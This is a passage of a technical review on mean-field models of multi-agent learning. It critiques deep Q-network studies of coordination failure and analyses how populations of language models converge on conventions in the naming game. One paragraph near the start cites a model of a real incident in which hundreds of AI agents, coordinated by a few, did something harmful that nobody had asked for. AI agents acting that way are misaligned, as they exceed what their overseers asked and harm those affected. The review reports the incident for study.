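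Changing one agent's choice shows the difference between a well-mixed population and the star. In a well-mixed population of 1,000, switching one agent from A to B directly changes the agreement level by 0.002. If the hub of the star is fixed on B, each outer agent chooses B 98% of the time at T = 0.25 with a payoff of 1 for a match. If the hub is fixed on A, they choose A equally often. Averaging over this population would make it look as if 100 agents had converged on a convention, when they had copied the hub.

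Whether we can average over agents also depends on how their payoffs are combined. Adding up payoffs makes well-connected agents less random than the rest, so no single average describes them all. In the simulations of Wang and colleagues, averaging the payoffs removed this difference, which probably helps to explain why they had so little difficulty with hub-dominated networks.

An agent's influence can come from what it does as well as from its place in a contact network. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) presents a mean-field model of a real incident in which a large population of AI agents did something harmful that nobody had asked them to do. The model covers the several hundred agents that responded but not the few that coordinated them. Graber leaves separate treatment of the coordinators to a future model.

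### Repairs and what they cost

If the agents fall into a few distinct types, the analyst can write one population equation for each type. Each type responds to the averages of all the others, weighted by how strongly the types interact. Laurière shows that agents within a type must still be interchangeable, and each type must itself be large. Splitting 1,000 agents into 50 types leaves 20 in each, and the typical chance deviation in agreement level rises from 0.03 for the whole population to 0.22 for each type.

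**Degree classes** apply the same idea to contact networks by giving agents with the same number of neighbours their own average. *Learning Mean Field Control on Sparse Graphs* (Fabian, Cui and Koeppl, 2025) uses one average for each degree up to a cutoff and a single average for all agents above it. It also accounts for the tendency of a random neighbour to be better connected than a random agent. Leaving out the hubs would be a poor approximation, because in a typical hub-dominated network the 96% of agents with at most five neighbours account for only about two thirds of all link ends.

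Fabian and colleagues tested the method on eight real networks. In an epidemic model on a network of about 87,000 email users, their prediction put 3.4% of agents in the wrong state on average, compared with 24.8% for a model designed for denser networks. A version that tracks neighbourhoods in more detail reduced the error to 2.7%, but it needed too much computation to run on two of their four problems. Degree classes cannot help on a grid or a ring, because all agents there belong to the same class.

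For those networks the analyst has to track the correlations. *Extended Pair Approximation of Evolutionary Game on Complex Networks* (2008) sets out a pair approximation, which follows the share of agents playing A and the shares of neighbouring pairs playing AA, AB and BB. For log-linear learners, this gives the exact thresholds on the ring and the random network. It puts the square grid's threshold too high, at the same value as the random network's, because pairs contain no information about loops. Gleeson and colleagues found the same limitation in a model of agents that copy a random neighbour. The pair approximation matched simulations on a random network of degree 3, but not on one with the same degrees in which every agent belonged to a triangle. *q-deformed evolutionary dynamics in simple matrix games* (2024) reports good agreement on networks where all agents have the same degree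 and larger deviations on irregular ones, particularly when agents have few neighbours.

Modeling pairs of Q-learners takes much more computation than modeling single agents. With two actions, each agent has two Q-values, so a numerical solution of the population equation with 100 points for each value needs 10,000 cells. The density for pairs covers four values and needs 100 million cells.

Graphons suit networks in which each agent is linked to a sizeable fraction of all the others. A graphon is the limit of a growing dense network, written as a function W(u, v) for the strength of interaction between agents at positions u and v on a scale from 0 to 1. Each position has its own average, so the method can represent gradual differences between agents. A model with several types is the special case in which W is constant within blocks. However, the method requires the number of neighbours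 to grow in proportion to the population. If agents keep four neighbours while the population grows, the fraction of possible links that exist falls to zero, and the ordinary graphon becomes zero too. Most large real networks are sparse in this sense, as *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* (2026) points out, and the theory for them is less developed.

None of these methods captures an agent that matters as an individual. For that case, theorists keep a few "major" agents separate and average over the rest. *Major-Minor Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classifies agents as minor if they affect others only through the average, and as major otherwise. In the star, the hub is the major agent. Once its choice is known, the outer agents choose independently and averaging over them works well.

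Every decision by a major player changes the mean field. *Lipschitz solutions to mean field games with a major player and applications* (2026) explains that this complicates the condition for an equilibrium. The analyst can no longer predict a single path for the average and needs a separate path for each sequence of choices the major players might make. One hub with two actions gives two cases per round, while ten such agents give 1,024. The method also requires knowing in advance which agents are major, and in a population of identical programs the replacement experiment may be the only way to find out.

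## Testing the predictions on deep Q-networks

The mean-field equations leave out a deep Q-network's neural network, its store of past experience and the changing situations it faces. Two recent studies searched systematically for the conditions under which groups of these networks fail. Yamaguchi (November 2025) varied the size and crowding of a grid world. Weng and Lee (January 2026) varied how much 900 agents explored while learning to play a prisoner's dilemma. Both studies report boundaries that look like phase transitions, but neither result can be accepted as it stands.

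### Success and failure on crowded grids

In Yamaguchi's task, all agents have to reach a single goal on a square grid. An agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay where it is. Each step costs 0.005 and reaching the goal earns 1, after which the agent stays put. An episode can last up to 64 steps on the smallest grid and 256 on the largest. The grids had four sizes and agents filled between 3% and 50% of the cells, which gives these numbers of agents:

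| Side of grid | 3.125% full | 6.25% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 16 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| 24 | 18 | 36 | 72 | 144 | 288 |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | not run |

Each of the 19 conditions ran with 50 random seeds for up to 1,500 episodes. The agents learned with Double DQN, a version of the deep Q-network in which one network picks the best next action and a slowly updated copy estimates that action's value. They began by moving at random, and the share of random moves fell to 1% after about 230 episodes.

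Yamaguchi places every condition on a map with two axes. The success rate is the share of test episodes, with exploration switched off, in which every agent reaches the goal. The stability index comes from the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γ Q(next situation) − Q(current situation and action)

which compares the network's estimate with the reward it then received plus the discounted value of the next situation. If v is the variance of this error in one condition and v_max is the largest variance in any condition, the index is 1 − v/v_max. It is 0 where the errors vary most and close to 1 where they hardly vary.

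The map has three regimes. On small, sparse grids both measures are high, and Yamaguchi calls this the coordinated phase. On large or crowded grids success is close to zero, and the population is "jammed" or disordered. In the fragile region between them, coordination forms and breaks down repeatedly. For example, 16 agents on the grid of side 16 soon learned to arrive at about the same time, whereas with 18 agents on the grid of side 24, arrival times repeatedly drew together and drifted apart.

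Yamaguchi's explanation is that the averaged environment each agent faces drifts while the others learn. The paper calls this "kernel drift", after the transition kernel, which gives the probability that an agent's action leads to each possible next situation. Suppose a step into a neighbouring cell succeeds unless another agent gets there first. If others get there first 10% of the time early in training and 40% later, the step's success rate falls from 90% to 60%. According to Yamaguchi, agents coordinate while drift is weak, drift competes with synchronisation in the fragile region, and noise in the network's updates dominates on the most crowded grids.

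### What the number of agents explains

Because success requires every agent to arrive, the success rate would fall as the number of agents grows even if the agents did not interact, as the earlier calculation for 288 agents showed. If each agent arrives 99% of the time, all agents arrive 98% of the time with two agents, 72% with 32, and about 8% with 256. The agents coordinated in the sparse corner of the map, which also has the fewest agents.

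The way Yamaguchi draws the borders makes this worse. The reference point on each axis is the 60th percentile of the 19 results, which (barring ties) puts eight conditions above it and eleven below, whatever the results are. If every population had succeeded at least 90% of the time, most would still count as low. Yamaguchi then measures each condition's distance from the reference point:

distance = √[(success − reference success)² + (stability − reference stability)²]

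Conditions at a distance below about 0.4 are in the fragile region. Those further away are coordinated on the good side and jammed on the bad side.

Agents that do not interact can produce this pattern. If each agent arrives 98% of the time and stability is the same everywhere, the reference success rate for the 19 populations is 52%, the rate for 32 agents. Two agents succeed 96% of the time, more than 0.4 above the reference, so they count as coordinated. Populations of 4 to 72 agents fall within 0.4 of the reference and count as fragile. Those with 128 or more succeed less than 8% of the time and count as jammed. The two borders look sharp even though success declines smoothly and only the number of agents changes.

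The number of agents does not fully explain the published map. Yamaguchi places the case with 128 agents on a grid of side 16 near the fragile region, but the case with 72 agents on a grid of side 24 in the jammed region. Two extra agents can't explain the contrast between the groups of 16 and 18 agents either. Grid size evidently matters, but a large grid is also harder for a single learner. If we ignore the walls, an agent moving at random gets about 7 cells from its start in an episode on the smallest grid and about 14 on the largest, which is four times as wide. The study has no runs with a single agent, so we cannot tell from the map how much of the difficulty comes from finding the goal and how much from learning together.

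A better baseline for the success rate would be qᴺ, where q is the share of individual agents that arrive. If 32 agents each arrived 95% of the time, independently of one another, the success rate would be 19%. A measured rate of 60% would mean that failures cluster in the same episodes, and a rate of 5% would suggest that agents obstruct one another. Yamaguchi's design also has three conditions with 32 agents, at densities of 3%, 12.5% and 50%, so any difference among them must come from density or grid size.

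### Episodes that stop too early

The stopping rule raises a further doubt. Yamaguchi ends an episode once the group's accumulated reward reaches 0.8N, where N is the number of agents. Since each arrival adds 1 and each step subtracts 0.005, this happens when the share of agents that have arrived reaches

0.8 + 0.005 × (average number of steps taken per agent so far)

If the agents have taken 20 steps on average, the episode ends with 90% of them at the goal. In a population of 256, about 26 would still be on their way, and the episode would count as a failure because not every agent had arrived. The rule cuts nobody off if the average exceeds 40 steps, so it penalises only the faster groups.

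The rule can't affect the two smallest populations, because their targets, 1.6 for two agents and 3.2 for four, are reached only when every agent arrives. With eight agents the target is 6.4, so seven quick arrivals are enough to end the episode. The two unaffected conditions are again in the coordinated corner.

This may have distorted the published success rates if the rule also applied in the test episodes. Yamaguchi states the rule for episodes in general and mentions no exception for testing. The paper is also inconsistent about when success was measured. According to the methods, it was measured in separate tests without exploration, but according to the caption of the main map, both measures come from the last quarter of training. Rerunning the saved networks to the full time limit would settle the matter and take little compute.

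### Is drift the cause?

Yamaguchi infers drift from the variance of the temporal-difference error instead of measuring drift directly, but many other things change that variance. An agent that sometimes reaches the goal gets an occasional reward of 1, which can produce large errors even if no other agent is learning. An agent that never reaches the goal receives −0.005 at every step. With the discount factor of 0.95, its value settles at −0.1 and its errors almost vanish. A population that fails completely can therefore have a high stability index.

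The reported results on this index also conflict. According to the main text, the variance rises with density and stability falls as the grid grows. According to the appendix, the variance depends mainly on grid size and is smaller on large grids. These accounts cannot both be right, since the index is the inverse of the variance. The appendix also places the unstable border at a peak of the index, where learning should be most stable.

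Non-stationarity can be measured directly. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition* (2021) defines the non-stationarity an agent faces by how far the other agents' joint policy moves between updates. Computing this separately for every agent is intractable in general, but the paper proves that the change in the joint policy of all agents bounds it. The calculation would be simpler in Yamaguchi's system because all the agents use one network. An analyst could save the network at two points in training, give both versions the same situations, and count how often the preferred action differs.

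That single network is easy to overlook because the paper calls its agents independent learners. They are independent in that each acts on its own observations and no central controller evaluates the group's actions, but they share all their weights and one store of experience. To let them behave differently, Yamaguchi gives the network N extra inputs, one per agent, and sets only the acting agent's input to 1.

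Sharing the store also changes the age of the training data. Two agents on the smallest grid need at least 780 episodes, more than half of the training, to fill its 100,000 places, while 288 agents can fill it in two full-length episodes. Crowded populations therefore train on much fresher data but lose rare successes much sooner, and the map does not separate this effect from that of density.

When Yamaguchi removed the identifiers, success became equally poor at every density, the variance of the errors stayed low, and the three regimes disappeared, but the network's updates became several times larger. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents are necessary for drift. The test covered only the two smaller grids, with 25 seeds, and the conclusion depends on redefining drift as the difference between one agent's kernel and the average over all agents. Identical agents have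 no such differences, but their common policy still changes over time, and the value of each action changes with it, as in the matching game.

Removing the identifiers also means that two agents sharing a network will choose the same action whenever they receive the same inputs and exploration is switched off. If one needs to give way, both go or both wait, which alone could cause failure at every density. The ablation still establishes that identifiers matter a great deal in a shared network, whatever their effect on drift.

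### Exploration and cooperation among 900 agents

Weng and Lee studied a different kind of failure. Their 900 agents sit on a 30 by 30 grid whose opposite edges are joined, and each plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours in every round. The payoffs match those in the earlier prisoner's dilemma table, except that the gain from defecting, which was 0.2 there, is now d. This is the harshness of the dilemma, and it ranges from 0.10 to 0.40. Each agent's reward is its average payoff over the four games.

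Their shared network trains for 95,000 rounds on a replay buffer of the whole population's last 100 rounds. The temperature falls steadily during training, and Weng and Lee define exploration strength as the average temperature over the first half of that decline. For example, a fall from 1 to 0.1 gives an exploration strength of 0.775. Learning stops for the last 5,000 rounds and the temperature is 0.10 in every condition, so exploration can affect the final result only through what the network has learned.

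Averaged over 30 seeds, cooperation fell steadily as exploration or harshness increased. At d = 0.25 it stayed fairly high up to an exploration strength of about 0.2 and then declined. Grids with 1,600 and 2,500 agents gave nearly the same curve. Changing the hidden layer size, replay buffer, discount factor, loss function or optimiser also left the curve nearly the same, except that it changed how much the agents cooperated when they explored little.

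The simple population equation doesn't predict this decline. Defecting earns d more than cooperating whatever a neighbour does, so the behaviour of others doesn't affect the choice of agents without memory. The equation then has a single fixed point, at which the share of cooperators is 1/(1 + exp(d/T)). This share rises with temperature, without a threshold. For d = 0.25, it is 8% at T = 0.10 and 44% at T = 1. The high level of cooperation at low exploration is therefore what needs explaining.

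A lack of data may be part of the answer. Suppose the network values cooperation above defection by 1 in some situation. At T = 0.10 an agent there defects about once in 22,000 choices, so if all agents are in that situation, only about four of the 90,000 stored experiences show what defection earns. Goll and colleagues' pair of Q-learners went through a cooperative phase of about two million steps for a similar reason, while Weng and Lee train for only 95,000 steps. More exploration would supply the missing experiences and reveal that defection pays. Longer runs at low exploration would show whether the cooperation lasts.

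Weng and Lee instead attribute the failure to the network's internal representation, which they say cannot keep cooperative and defecting behaviour apart when it receives conflicting signals from 900 agents. Their main evidence is the value gap, the average absolute difference between the values of the two actions, which shrinks towards zero as exploration increases while the values remain bounded. The bounded values rule out diverging estimates as the cause, but the shrinking gap fits badly with the claim that agents learn to prefer defection. At T = 0.10, an agent with a gap of 0.01 chooses its preferred action only 52.5% of the time, so about half the population would cooperate. For 90% of agents to defect, the gap would have to be about 0.22.

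As coordination failures, a vanishing gap means no agreement, whereas a strong preference for defection means agreement on the worse option. Weng and Lee tried to check the network's preference by testing it without exploration, but by their description the test used a temperature of 1, which makes choices more random than 0.10 does. They needed a temperature close to 0.

Limited capacity probably doesn't explain the decline either. The network's five inputs are each 0 or 1, so there are only 32 possible input combinations, and 96 hidden units are enough to store any pair of values for each. Larger hidden layers did not prevent the decline. Replacing the network with a shared table of 32 rows would test whether deep learning plays any part in the result.

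Averages over seeds may also hide how individual populations behaved. Average cooperation of 55% can mean that every population cooperated about half the time, or that just over half the populations cooperated fully and the rest not at all. The second is quite possible when one network controls every agent, and a smooth average would then hide an abrupt change in each run.

### Why a shared policy is part of the interaction structure

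Weight sharing is part of the interaction structure, although designers usually treat it as a way to save computation. When one agent's reward changes the shared network, the choices of all the other agents change too, including those it never meets. A shared policy therefore connects every pair of agents, in addition to the links of the contact network.

Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, show how large the effect can be. They trained the same kind of agents with separate networks, with one shared network, and with a shared network that also received identifiers. One game rewarded identical actions and the other rewarded different actions. The average scores over ten seeds, with a maximum of 1, were:

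| Rewarded actions | Agents | Separate | Shared | Shared with identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Identical | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Different | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Different | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

With 16 agents, sharing a network turned almost complete failure into perfect coordination in the first game and did the opposite in the second. Identifiers made the shared network somewhat better at choosing different actions and much worse at choosing identical ones. Tessera and colleagues attribute the difficulty to conflicting updates, where a change that suits one agent undoes a change that suited another with similar observations.

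*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes parameter sharing as a constraint that all agents' parameters be equal, and gives an example in which the resulting loss grows exponentially with the number of agents. Suppose a team of ten agents succeeds only if the first five choose A and the last five choose B. With separate policies, they can succeed every time. If they share a policy and have identical inputs, each chooses A with the same probability. The best probability is one half, and the team then succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average.

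When a large population plays the matching game with a single shared pair of values, one for A and one for B, and no other inputs, all agents choose A with the same probability and make their draws independently. Neighbours are then no more likely to match than strangers, as the mean-field equation assumes. If learning is slow, the equation should therefore hold on any contact network with equal degrees. With four neighbours, agreement would disappear at T = 2 on both the square grid and the random network, whereas log-linear learners lose it at 1.13 and 1.44 respectively. Inputs that describe an agent's neighbours restore some of the local correlation.

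Weng and Lee tested the effect of sharing a network by dividing their agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. At each level of exploration, they found the harshest dilemma in which cooperation stayed above a set threshold. With one network, this limit fell steadily as exploration increased. With ten, it fell at first, then levelled off and partly recovered. They conclude that less sharing makes cooperation more robust.

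The two limits use different criteria, though, with cooperation set at 55% for the single network and 15% for the ten. Weng and Lee chose the lower figure because the groups cooperated much less to begin with. A grouped population with 20% cooperators therefore counts as having survived, while a fully shared one with 50% counts as having collapsed. They say they compare only the shapes of the curves, but a change of shape near 15% is little help in working out how to keep cooperation high.

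The low baseline is more informative than the shape, and a short calculation suggests its cause. Take d = 0.25 and a population in which everyone cooperates and earns 1. If the single network switches to defection, all 900 agents defect and earn 0. If one of ten networks switches, about nine in ten of its agents' neighbours still cooperate, so its agents earn about 0.9 × 1.25, or 1.13, which is more than they earned by cooperating. A group gains by defecting whenever its members make up less than a fifth of their own neighbours. Full sharing can thus sustain cooperation by making the population act as one player, but independent exploration weakens this effect because the network then learns from cases in which agents defect alone.

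Nobody has tested this account, but results for fully separate learners are consistent with it. Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025), in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, report that Q-learners with their own tables, on a fully occupied grid, typically end up mostly defecting. Their agents used somewhat different payoffs and took a random action 2% of the time, so the comparison is loose. Still, cooperation is high with one network, much lower with ten, and very low with one table per agent. If sharing helps to create the cooperation that exploration then destroys, it is only partly right to call sharing the cause of the collapse.

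### Telling the network about its own training

Weng and Lee also suspected that the network fails because its inputs don't show when in training an experience occurred. Four cooperating neighbours may reflect stable cooperation at one stage and chance at another. Weng and Lee therefore tried adding two inputs. The current temperature helped a little at low and intermediate exploration but left cooperation below the original level when exploration was strong. A coarse indicator of training progress helped a lot, but only in a narrow intermediate range. With both inputs, cooperation held steady and even rose slightly as exploration increased.

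This is the most useful result in the study for a designer, since adding two inputs takes almost no effort, but it is weaker as evidence about the cause. The temperature falls linearly during training, so within any run it already indicates how far training has progressed. The second input therefore adds no information, yet it changed the outcome. Something else must contribute, such as the scale of the inputs or the way the network extrapolates to the final test. A control with two uninformative inputs would help separate these possibilities.

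### Contact networks under shared and separate policies

The measured curves do not support the claim in Weng and Lee's abstract that random contact networks eliminate cooperation. At d = 0.25, the three networks in which every agent has four neighbours (the square grid, a modular network and a random network) gave nearly the same cooperation at each level of exploration. Only the small-world network, which mixes local links with some long-range ones, had low cooperation even when agents explored little.

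Weng and Lee attribute the exception to long-range links, which spread influence quickly. But a random network of degree 4 has at least as many long-range links, and cooperation there was as high as on the grid. Unequal numbers of neighbours may matter instead. The usual way to build a small-world network redirects links at random, which leaves some agents with more than four neighbours and others with fewer, while the shared Q-network has exactly four inputs for neighbours. Testing a small-world network with equal degrees would show whether the long-range links or the unequal degrees are responsible.

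The other three nearly coincide, as one would expect if a shared policy weakens the influence of the contact network. This does not prove that it does, because in this dilemma the advantage of defecting is the same whatever the neighbours do, so the network can matter only through the agents' responses to one another's past actions.

When agents have separate Q-networks, how the agents are linked can make a large difference. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) gave each of 32 agents its own deep Q-network. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours, and each Q-network's only input was the opponent's previous action. Populations trained for 100,000 rounds on 100 contact networks of each of three types.

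Agents with many neighbours defected more. When the probability of a link between each pair was above 0.2, most populations ended in complete mutual defection. Son and colleagues explain this by reciprocity. An agent benefits from cooperating steadily with a partner that copies its last move, but an agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same partner twice in a row, so it rarely receives the reward for cooperating.

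Son and colleagues used small-world networks that averaged four neighbours per agent and differed only in how many links were redirected. Mutual defection stayed below 60% of interactions when the average distance between agents was more than 3.5 links, and could exceed 90% when it was less than 3. They suggest that defection spreads from neighbour to neighbour and takes over sooner when distances are short. Redirecting links also breaks up triangles and makes degrees unequal, so distance may not be the only cause. Distance should matter less in Weng and Lee's population, because a change in the shared weights reaches all 900 agents at once. The two studies also differ in many other ways, including the game's payoffs and the number of agents, and no experiment has yet trained the same agents on the same contact networks with and without shared weights.

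### How far the experiments test mean-field theory

Neither Yamaguchi nor Weng and Lee derive their boundaries from a mean-field equation, so their results could neither match nor contradict the theory. Yamaguchi's kernel averages over the other agents' actions, as a mean-field model would, but the paper calculates no density or grid size at which coordination should fail, and it leaves a rigorous account to future work. It sets its boundaries at percentiles of its own results. This leaves a modest finding that success for the whole group falls as grids become larger and more crowded, and the number of agents alone could explain most of that decline.

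The decline that Weng and Lee report is more robust, since it recurs across population sizes and training settings. It counts against using the memoryless equation for this system, because that equation predicts the opposite trend. To be testable on this system, an equation would have to include the agents' responses to their neighbours' last actions and treat the 900 agents as one learner.

A direct test would use the matching game with four neighbours and give each agent a separate Q-network with no inputs about the neighbours. The experimenter would hold the temperature constant within each run, raise it from one set of runs to the next, and record the absolute agreement level at the end of each run. On the square grid, agreement should disappear between the thresholds of 1.13 and 2 calculated earlier. On the random network, it should disappear at a higher temperature than on the grid.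 Giving all agents one shared Q-network should then move both thresholds to about 2. If they did not move, the argument that sharing makes averaging exact would be wrong for deep learners.

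## Predicting what a population of language models will agree on

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, and during a task it adapts only through its prompt, which contains a record of recent rounds. It therefore has no update rule from which to derive a population equation. The analyst has to show the model every possible record, measure how often it picks each option in response, and build the equation from those frequencies.

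### The naming game

Most of this work uses the naming game, a version of the matching game in which randomly paired agents each choose a word and both gain if the words match. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) ran it with live language models. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model chose among ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt listed the agent's last five rounds but did not mention that the agent belonged to a group.

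Flint Ashery and colleagues tested populations of four models, and all of them came to use a single letter. Three models took about 15 population rounds, each with as many meetings as there are agents. Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Populations settled on some letters far more often than others. This happened even when the only options were Q and M, which agents with no memory chose about equally often. The researchers call this a collective bias because it does not appear when an agent is tested before its first meeting.

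### From a table of choices to an equation

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, kept the payoffs and the five-round memory but allowed only two words, so that they could list every memory an agent might have. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4⁵, or 1,024, full memories, and 1,365 including the shorter ones from the start of the game. For each memory, they gave the model the matching prompt and recorded in a table the probabilities it assigned to the two words at a temperature of 0.5. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in the table and draws a word using those probabilities. This takes so little computation that the simulations ran with up to a million agents, according to a university statement by Quadir.

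To check the table, they sampled 1,000 live answers from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, for each of the 64 full memories of three rounds. For four of the 64, the answers differed from the table at the 5% significance level, and chance alone would produce about three such differences. Simulated populations also agreed closely with live ones in three test cases. But the live populations had only 20 or 50 runs per group size, so a difference of ten percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

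The population equation tracks the share x_k of agents that have memory k:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The sum runs over all pairs of memories i and j. In a large, well-mixed population, an agent with memory i meets one with memory j with probability x_i x_j. Let q(i) be the measured probability that an agent with memory i chooses word A. Both agents then choose A with probability q(i)q(j), only the first does with probability q(i)(1 − q(j)), and the other two outcomes follow in the same way. The first agent adds the new round to its memory and drops the oldest. P_k(i, j) is the probability of the outcome that turns memory i into memory k. The term −x_k accounts for agents leaving memory k when they interact. One unit of time is one interaction per agent.

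The equation serves the same purpose as Hu, Leung and Leung's equation for Q-learners, but uses 1,365 memories instead of a plane of Q-values. It contains no payoffs or learning rate. The 100 and −50 points affect the models only as text in the prompt, so anyone who changes them has to measure the table again.

### A memory of one round

An example in which agents remember only one round is small enough to write out. Let x be the share of agents choosing A, and suppose agents always repeat a word that has just matched. The last column gives the probabilities that Flint Ashery and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 70B after one round, with M as word A and Q as word B.

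| The agent's last round | Share of agents | Chance of choosing A next | Measured for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A, partner chose A | x² | 1 | 0.990 |
| Chose A, partner chose B | x(1 − x) | s | 0.005 |
| Chose B, partner chose A | x(1 − x) | w | 0.951 |
| Chose B, partner chose B | (1 − x)² | 0 | 0.003 |

After a mismatch, then, this model nearly always switches to its partner's word. Multiplying each share by the chance beside it, adding up and subtracting x gives

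dx/dt = (s + w − 1) · x(1 − x)

The population rests at x = 0 and at x = 1, where all agents agree. If s + w is above 1, a few agents choosing A in a population that has agreed on B will multiply until A takes over. If it is below 1, they die out. The measured values add up to 0.956, so Q should win slowly. (With the measured 0.990 and 0.003 in place of 1 and 0, the population comes to rest with about 6% choosing M.)

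Live populations of this model, which remember five rounds, instead favour M so strongly that even a population in full agreement on Q moves to M without outside pressure. The slight tilt towards Q after one round is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and a second remembered round reverses it. When an agent has chosen M against a partner's Q, then switched to Q and met a partner's M, it returns to M 85% of the time. With M and Q swapped, it returns to Q only 45% of the time. Such differences in how agents respond to mirrored memories produce the collective bias, and a test of agents without memory cannot detect them.

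### Stability and basins of attraction

When agents remember five rounds, full agreement on a word is a fixed point if an agent whose remembered rounds were all matches on that word is certain to choose it again. Softmax never gives certainty, so this condition holds only approximately. In their simulations, Flint and colleagues count a population of N agents as agreed once 98% of the last 3N meetings were matches.

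An agreement's stability can be tested by giving a tiny share of agents other memories and calculating how that share changes. This is the same test as the sign of s + w − 1, except that there are now 1,364 shares to follow. A matrix describes how they change together, and the agreement is stable if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is negative, because deviations then die out, whereas they grow if it is positive. For Llama 3.1 and the words "straight" and "gay", the eigenvalue is 0.255 at agreement on "straight" and −0.060 at agreement on "gay". A few deviations from "straight" therefore double after about three interactions per agent, while deviations from "gay" slowly disappear.

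Often both agreements are stable, which cannot happen with a one-round memory. Suppose agents choose A if at least two of their last three partners did, and with probability 0.2 if only one did. A population then ends with everyone on A if more than 2/7 of agents (about 29%) choose A at the start, and with everyone on B if fewer do. These two ranges of starting states are the basins of attraction of the two agreements. If each agent in a large population starts by tossing a fair coin, about 50% choose A, which is well inside the basin of A.

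Both agreements are stable in 32 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, according to the eigenvalues that Flint and colleagues list. The eigenvalues are not enough to predict which word will win in those cases, so the analyst has to solve the rate equation from the actual starting point, where every memory is empty.

### How interaction changes preferences

The 44 combinations come from eleven word pairs and four models: Phi-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and QwQ-32B. The words come from a benchmark of social stereotypes. For each combination, Flint and colleagues compared a memoryless agent's first choice with the outcome of 1,000 simulated runs of 24 agents.

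Interaction had three different effects in groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents. When agents chose between "American" and "Mexican", it amplified their existing preference for "Mexican". With "White" and "African", agents began neutral, but the groups came to favour "African". With "straight" and "gay", agents initially leaned towards "straight", but the groups came to favour "gay". In the classical naming game, where simple agents have a fixed preference, interaction only amplifies that preference.

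Agents' first choices are a poor guide to what the population will agree on. All four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but populations of Phi-4 and QwQ favoured "her", while populations of the other two favoured "his". Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean a mismatch between what agents prefer at first and what the group chooses, not a departure from human values.

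### When the outcome becomes certain

Larger groups were more predictable in every combination that reached agreement. In the published version, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) report how often GPT-4o populations settled on "African" rather than "White":

| Number of agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

(The 2025 preprint gave 62.6% for three agents.) The population size at which one word always wins varies widely. It is two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White".

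Basins of attraction explain why population size matters. If the first round of coin tosses decided the outcome in the three-round illustration, a group of 3 would start on the wrong side of the 29% boundary 12.5% of the time, a group of 24 about 1% of the time, and a group of 100 less than once in 100,000. The size needed to make the outcome nearly certain depends on how close the starting point is to the boundary. If the boundary were at 49%, 100 agents would often cross it by chance, and many thousands would be needed.

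In the matching game, the two actions are interchangeable, so the winner is random at any population size. But language models do not treat two words as interchangeable once they have some memory, so a large population of them has a predictable winner even if its agents start out neutral.

Tests on small groups can therefore be misleading about large populations. With Llama, the reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more agents. A group of three counts as having agreed after nine matches in a row, which can easily happen through early luck that follows the agents' first preferences. In a large population, luck averages out and the instability of "straight" determines the outcome.

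### Populations that never agree

Large Llama populations failed to agree on a word when choosing between "less" and "more" or between "old" and "young". They stayed mixed, the first form of coordination failure, even though every agent's prompt rewarded matching and smaller groups of the same agents did agree.

The rate equation explains the first pair well. Both eigenvalues are positive (0.207 for "less" and 0.169 for "more"), so when the population nears agreement on either word, deviations grow and drive it away. A small group can still agree if, by chance, every memory fills with the same word before any deviation occurs.

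The explanation is incomplete for "old" and "young". Agreement on "young" is unstable, with an eigenvalue of 0.048, while the eigenvalue for "old" is zero to within rounding error. Flint and colleagues attribute the failure to this combination. But Llama's eigenvalues for "husband" and "wife" have the same pattern, 0.092 and practically zero, and those populations do agree. When an eigenvalue is zero, the linear test is inconclusive and the outcome depends on nonlinear effects. The full rate equation, which includes these effects, does produce a mixed state for "old" and "young", so the theory still predicts the failure.

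### Evidence from other groups and models

Other researchers have measured the responses of language models in different games. The closest to the earlier theory is the work of De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They told an agent which of two opinions each of the other agents held and asked which it supported, with no memory and no reward for agreeing. For nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion mostly followed

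P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where m is the agreement level, β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own leaning. With h = 0 this is the softmax curve of the matching game, and agreement requires β above 1.

The formula predicts when a group can remain on an opinion that its members lean against. At β = 2, it can do so when h is between −0.27 and 0.27. With h = 0.2, an agent facing an evenly split group picks its preferred opinion 69% of the time, yet a group that starts on the other opinion stays there, with about 93% of agents supporting it. De Marzo and colleagues tested 20 opinion pairs per model, starting ten runs of each with 95% of agents on the disfavoured opinion. The calculated boundary correctly separated the pairs for which groups stayed on that opinion from those for which they returned to the preferred one. This is good independent support for the method, because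 they measured individual responses and used them to predict group behaviour.

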